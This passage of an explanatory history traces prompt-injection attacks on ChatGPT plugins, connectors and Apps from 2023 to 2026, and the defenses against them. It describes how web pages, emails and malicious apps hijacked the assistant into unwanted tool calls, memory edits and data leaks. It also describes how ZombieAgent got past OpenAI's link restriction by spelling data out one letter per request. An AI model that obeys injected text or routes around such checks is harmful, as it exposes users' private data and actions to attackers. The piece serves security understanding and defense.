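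The default also treated reading as less risky than writing. If a developer left out the flag, ChatGPT would always ask before a POST request, such as Kayak's flight search, but would offer "always allow" for a GET request, such as one that fetched the user's latest email. A user who clicked that button might get no warning when a web page later triggered the same request. Microsoft, which adopted the flag for its 365 Copilot assistant, recommends setting it to true for any action with side effects in the outside system, which may not include reading an email.

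### Built-in tools in May 2024

The flag applied to actions in custom GPTs, but ChatGPT also had tools that OpenAI had built. Rehberger tested these in May 2024 for *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* on Embrace The Red. His older web page attacks no longer worked, and other researchers told him they had noticed the same, but he got the attacks working again with small changes to the wording.

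One page made ChatGPT use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create a picture based on what ChatGPT had stored about the user. Others made ChatGPT add entries to its memory, which keeps information between conversations, or erase that memory. Rehberger estimated that the memory attacks worked nearly every time, far more often than Piltch's unwanted jokes had appeared a year earlier.

OpenAI was responsible for both the platform and the tools here, so there was no outside developer to add a confirmation. Rehberger credited OpenAI for the flag but found that most of his suggestions from 2023 still applied. He thought OpenAI might now be using another model to check whether ChatGPT's output matched the user's request. That could explain why the old attacks failed but reworded ones succeeded.

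Rehberger wanted a control that didn't depend on recognizing an attack. ChatGPT would label outside text as untrusted, track where it went, and stop calling sensitive tools automatically once such text was in the context. This could stop even a newly worded attack, but it would also interrupt a user who wanted ChatGPT to read a web page and remember something from it. It also wouldn't prevent every unwanted call, because, as he noted, a model can call a tool by mistake.

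## 2023 to 2026: later research and the return of third-party apps

Rehberger looked for vulnerable plugins one at a time. In the summer of 2023, Iqbal and colleagues examined the whole plugin store and asked how each party could harm the others.

### A survey of the plugin store

The researchers began with known attacks on websites, phones and smart-home devices and kept those that might work on ChatGPT. They looked for new attacks by considering what plugins, users and the platform could each do. Their taxonomy groups attacks by the parties involved (a plugin and a user, a plugin and the platform, or two plugins) and by the attacker's goal, such as taking over an account or collecting personal data.

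They then checked the taxonomy against the 268 plugins they had collected. They read each plugin's manifest and API specification. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the suspicious feature in ChatGPT. They revised the taxonomy when an attack they had imagined proved impossible or when they found a new one.

Twelve plugins could capture requests meant for another plugin. Tira, an online beauty shop, had its own plugin, and a plugin called Jio covered several shops, including Tira. When the researchers enabled both and asked for Tira, ChatGPT called Jio. Fourteen plugins could capture requests on a whole topic. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to always use its plugin for any travel question, and when the researchers tested this on June 9 with two other travel plugins enabled, ChatGPT still used Expedia's. If the description had the same wording in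 May, it may help explain why ChatGPT called Expedia so readily in Rehberger's and Piltch's tests.

A plugin's description could also affect a conversation in which the user never called the plugin. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for Amazon sellers, included an instruction to reply only in English. With AMZPRO enabled but unused, ChatGPT replied in English to a question written in Urdu.

CPRF fits this taxonomy only loosely. The nearest category is influencing the requests that another plugin receives. For example, when a user's request takes two plugins, the first could return altered data that ChatGPT passes to the second. Two plugins showed the potential for this. In this category, though, the first plugin is the attacker, whereas WebPilot was not malicious and only delivered a third party's page. Iqbal and colleagues did mention that a plugin's reply could point ChatGPT to a page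 with hostile instructions, and cited Rehberger's post on Chat with Code.

The counts describe what plugins could do. The researchers mounted no attacks and found no proof of malicious intent, so the counts don't measure how often a forged call would have succeeded. They also chose not to test OpenAI's review by submitting a malicious plugin, because it might have harmed users and because it was already publicly known that one person reviewed all the plugins.

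OpenAI thanked the researchers but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed and recommended running each plugin in its own sandbox, with a defined way to share information between sandboxes, much as browsers separate websites.

### The same weakness in other products

In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger sorted his findings by whether they damaged confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional goals of information security. He put the Chat with Code attack under confidentiality, along with the email theft. The attack could also count as a loss of integrity, since the page changed a user's settings, but the main harm was that private code became public.

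The survey also describes a similar email theft in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In February 2024, instructions in a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed this in July. Rehberger listed 11 products in which he had found the image leak, including some from Google and Anthropic. One researcher's findings can't establish how common the problem was, but they show that it wasn't limited to ChatGPT's plugins.

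### Connectors and ZombieAgent

By 2025, users could link ChatGPT to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and other services through a built-in feature called connectors. A mailbox holds private data and accepts text from anyone who knows the address, so an attacker could send text to it instead of having to wait for the user to open a web page.

The security company Radware exploited this twice. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes the first attack, ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent open the attacker's web address with private information from Gmail added to it. The 2023 email theft had ended in almost the same way. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as they appeared.

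Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got around this. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in order. Rehberger had used the same method two years earlier to leak the word "hi" past OpenAI's image check. Leaking the summary of Ruth's email this way would take about a hundred requests, but they would come from OpenAI's servers, where the user couldn't see them. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail.

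The company also made the attack persist between conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT's memory in any chat that had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file the user shared with ChatGPT could therefore add an instruction to memory that made ChatGPT fetch the attacker's email and follow it whenever the user sent a message.

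Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and three days later sent a version with a 100 percent success rate, though Radware doesn't say how many attempts that rate is based on. OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16. According to the Ars Technica story *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), after the fix ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link was in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat.

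OpenAI later described this rule for links in general. Single-letter addresses can exist in advance, unlike an address that contains stolen data, so they are less certain to be missing from the index.

### ChatGPT Apps

OpenAI reopened ChatGPT to interactive third-party services on October 6, 2025, with ChatGPT Apps. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) counted 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026, 32 of them OpenAI's own. The developer of a third-party app runs a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard current assistants use to connect to outside tools. An app can also display its own buttons, forms and maps in the chat.

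The apps share one context, as plugins did. Users chose up to three plugins for each conversation, but an app is available in every chat once the user has connected it. ChatGPT can call the app whenever it seems relevant, even if the user didn't add it to that chat.

In this study, the attacker is the developer of a malicious app. Apps have a function that posts a message into the chat for the model to answer, and 75 apps used it when the researchers checked. A recipe app, for instance, can use it to ask about substitute ingredients, but a malicious app can use it to give the model instructions about other apps.

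The researchers built an app that recommended tourist attractions and another that searched for hotels. A user asked the first app for viewpoints in Tokyo and got a genuine list, but the app also posted a false message that the user needed to go to Osaka instead. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT searched in Osaka. The hotel app could not detect the error, and the user would probably blame it or ChatGPT.

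In the second style of attack, the message contained an instruction for ChatGPT to call the hotel app immediately, although the user hadn't asked for a hotel. This closely resembles the 2023 flight search.

Both styles worked on all six models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The attack needed different wording on GPT-5.2 Thinking, which treated the app's message as the user's own, so the attacker only had to phrase the message as a correction by the user.

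The researchers also found two undocumented settings that made the attack stronger. One gave the app's message the same priority as the platform's own instructions, and the other hid the message from the user. The attack worked without these settings, and none of the third-party apps whose code the researchers could analyze used either one.

The researchers ran several fresh conversations for each model and each style, so in that respect the evidence is better than in 2023. But they report only that the attacks succeeded, not how often. They wrote both apps themselves and never published them, so they didn't test whether the malicious one would pass OpenAI's review. Rehberger had used real plugins from the store, including Zapier's, which gave him access to a real mailbox. The hotel app had a single search tool and no private data.

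They tried ten ways for an app to influence GPT-5.5 Thinking. Four worked, including the tool's description, the same kind of text through which AMZPRO had changed ChatGPT's language in 2023. More encouragingly, when they put instructions in the data that a tool returned, the model received them but resisted every version. That data is the nearest equivalent to the web page that WebPilot returned, so the result suggests that this model was harder to attack by the 2023 route, though a determined attacker might still have found wording that worked.

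Wang and colleagues told OpenAI about the message function and the hidden settings on March 9, 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty, which treated prompt injection as a matter of model behavior. Both settings were still available in May. Radware had reported its attack through the same kind of program and gotten a fix, probably because it could show private data leaving ChatGPT. The Osaka attack misleads the user but doesn't leak anything.

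### Whether this was the first such attack

Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first documented confused-deputy attack on a deployed commercial platform where a language model works with several apps. This is wrong, at least as worded, because ChatGPT was already a commercial product with hundreds of third-party plugins in 2023, when Rehberger made it misuse both Zapier's plugin and Chat with Code. His Embrace The Red post about Chat with Code also named the "Confused Deputy Problem" as one of the challenges facing ChatGPT and its plugins.

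The paper cites neither Rehberger nor Iqbal and colleagues. It does mention plugins, and distinguishes them from apps because plugins couldn't display an interface or keep persistent state. Despite this difference, the model is the deputy in both cases.

They also present persistence as a distinguishing feature, since the false destination stays in the context until the user asks for a hotel. But injected text had already stayed active for the rest of a conversation in Samoilenko's attack of March 2023. The way the text enters the context does seem to be new. The platform gives every app a function for writing to the shared context, and the undocumented settings let an app use it invisibly and with the highest priority.

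### Separating the plan from the data

Wang and colleagues propose giving each app its own isolated context and having a model check whatever passes back to the main conversation. They concede that this can't be completely secure. A conventional operating system can check a message between two programs without acting on its contents, but a model has to read text to judge it, and the text may change its judgment. They conclude that no known technique can remove the remaining risk.

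Another approach is to plan the actions before the model reads any untrusted text. Willison's two-model design of April 2023 did this, but an attacker could still change the data those actions used. Suppose the user asks an assistant to send a document to the address in Ruth's latest email. An attacker who can alter that email can't add a step, but can change the address so that the document goes to the wrong person.

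In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues proposed a successor, CaMeL, that addresses this. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside content. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. As in Willison's design, a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. Before each tool call, the software checks the records against a set of rules and can block the call or ask the user. In this example, the records would show that the address came from an email, and the software could stop the document from going there.

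CaMeL would also have stopped the email theft, because a program for summarizing a web page has no step that opens a mailbox. The check doesn't depend on a model recognizing hostile text, so it avoids much of the difficulty that Wang and colleagues describe. However, a summary could still mislead the user by repeating lies from the page.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantees on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for assistants, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defense. Someone also has to write the rules, and frequent requests for approval bring back the problem of users clicking "OK" without reading. The design doesn't suit some useful requests, such as asking the assistant to do whatever an email from the user's manager says, because the email has to determine the plan.

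### Limits on tools and training

Developers can also limit what a hijacked model can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds to limit the damage. OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the model, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous when an attacker controls it. In the email theft, the web page was the source and the second WebPilot request was the sink.

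OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes limits that business customers can set on the inputs to each tool. An administrator can allow ChatGPT to email only approved domains, or to search only messages from approved senders. The second limit would help against ZombieAgent, because the attacker's email would never reach the model. These limits work even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instructions, but they also block legitimate requests, such as finding an email from a new customer. The whitepaper doesn't measure how often the limits stop attacks or block legitimate requests. The failed separation of memory and connectors shows that a limit has to cover every order in which the model can use its tools.

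As a third defense, OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions, with the platform's first, the user's second and text from tools last. To keep a web page from ever overriding the user, the models must follow this ranking perfectly and the software must label text correctly. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave an app's message the same rank as the user's instructions, and the undocumented setting gave it the same rank as the platform's. The other models followed the message even when it had the lowest rank.

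OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses. It also describes a 2025 attack that worked in 50 percent of tests. In an email that looked like a routine follow-up about staffing, the attacker claimed that the assistant had full authorization to retrieve and submit an employee's details. The email was much subtler than Rehberger's line of capitals. OpenAI writes that filters usually miss such attacks because recognizing them is as difficult as recognizing a lie.

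OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated search that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find attacks on the company's browser agent before criminals do. OpenAI had called prompt injection an open research question in June 2023, and in October 2025 Willison quoted the company's security chief calling it "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

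### OpenAI's rules in 2026

OpenAI now uses the word "plugin" for a package that can contain app connections, written instructions for the model, or both. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbids several things that researchers had found in the first store. Developers can't use a plugin's description to tell the model to prefer it over others or to use it more broadly than its purpose requires, which would rule out Expedia's 2023 wording. A tool can't tell the model to call another plugin to complete the tool's work. Developers must also list each operation separately for review, so a plugin like Chat with Code, which let the model choose from a library of commands, would probably fail.

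These rules bind developers, but the attacker in Rehberger's exploits was the author of a web page or an email, whom they don't bind. They may not stop a dishonest developer either. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, changes to a published plugin's server can go live after automated checks. Wang and colleagues point out that a malicious app could pass review with harmless text and later fetch something else from its server.

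The guidelines and ChatGPT's other safeguards meet some of Rehberger's requests from 2023:

| Rehberger's request | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| One plugin can't trigger another by default | Not met. A tool can't ask for this, but ChatGPT can still call one app after reading text from another. |
| ChatGPT shows the user which plugin it will call and what data it will send | Partly met. ChatGPT asks before external write actions and warns about unverified links. |
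| Plugins are isolated from the conversation history | Partly met. Apps can't request the full history, but their replies still enter the shared context. |
| Images can't carry data out unnoticed | Largely met, by checking addresses. |
| A security contract divides responsibility between OpenAI and developers | Partly met. OpenAI publishes detailed duties for developers, but ruled the attack between apps out of scope. |

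OpenAI now tells developers in *Security & Privacy* to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers, much as Rehberger had advised.

Wang and colleagues independently suggested something close to his first request. They proposed that ChatGPT ask the user before calling one app if another had just added text to the context. They expected this to reduce unwanted calls but also to show users more confirmation prompts.

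The guidelines also require three labels on every tool in an app, stating whether the tool only reads data, whether it could do something destructive, and whether it deals with the open internet or a limited private account. The labels help ChatGPT decide when to apply safeguards, but OpenAI says they don't replace human confirmation for irreversible operations.

A tool that fetches the user's latest email would be read-only, non-destructive and confined to a private account, so it would have the safest-looking value for all three labels. Yet a call of this kind exposed the user's mail in 2023.

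Administrators of business accounts can close this gap. According to OpenAI, they can make ChatGPT ask for confirmation before every read and write, only before writes, or only before important or sensitive actions. They can also allow broader use with fewer confirmations. The strictest setting would have interrupted the email theft before ChatGPT opened the mailbox, but it brings back the constant approvals Zapier's customers complained about in 2023.
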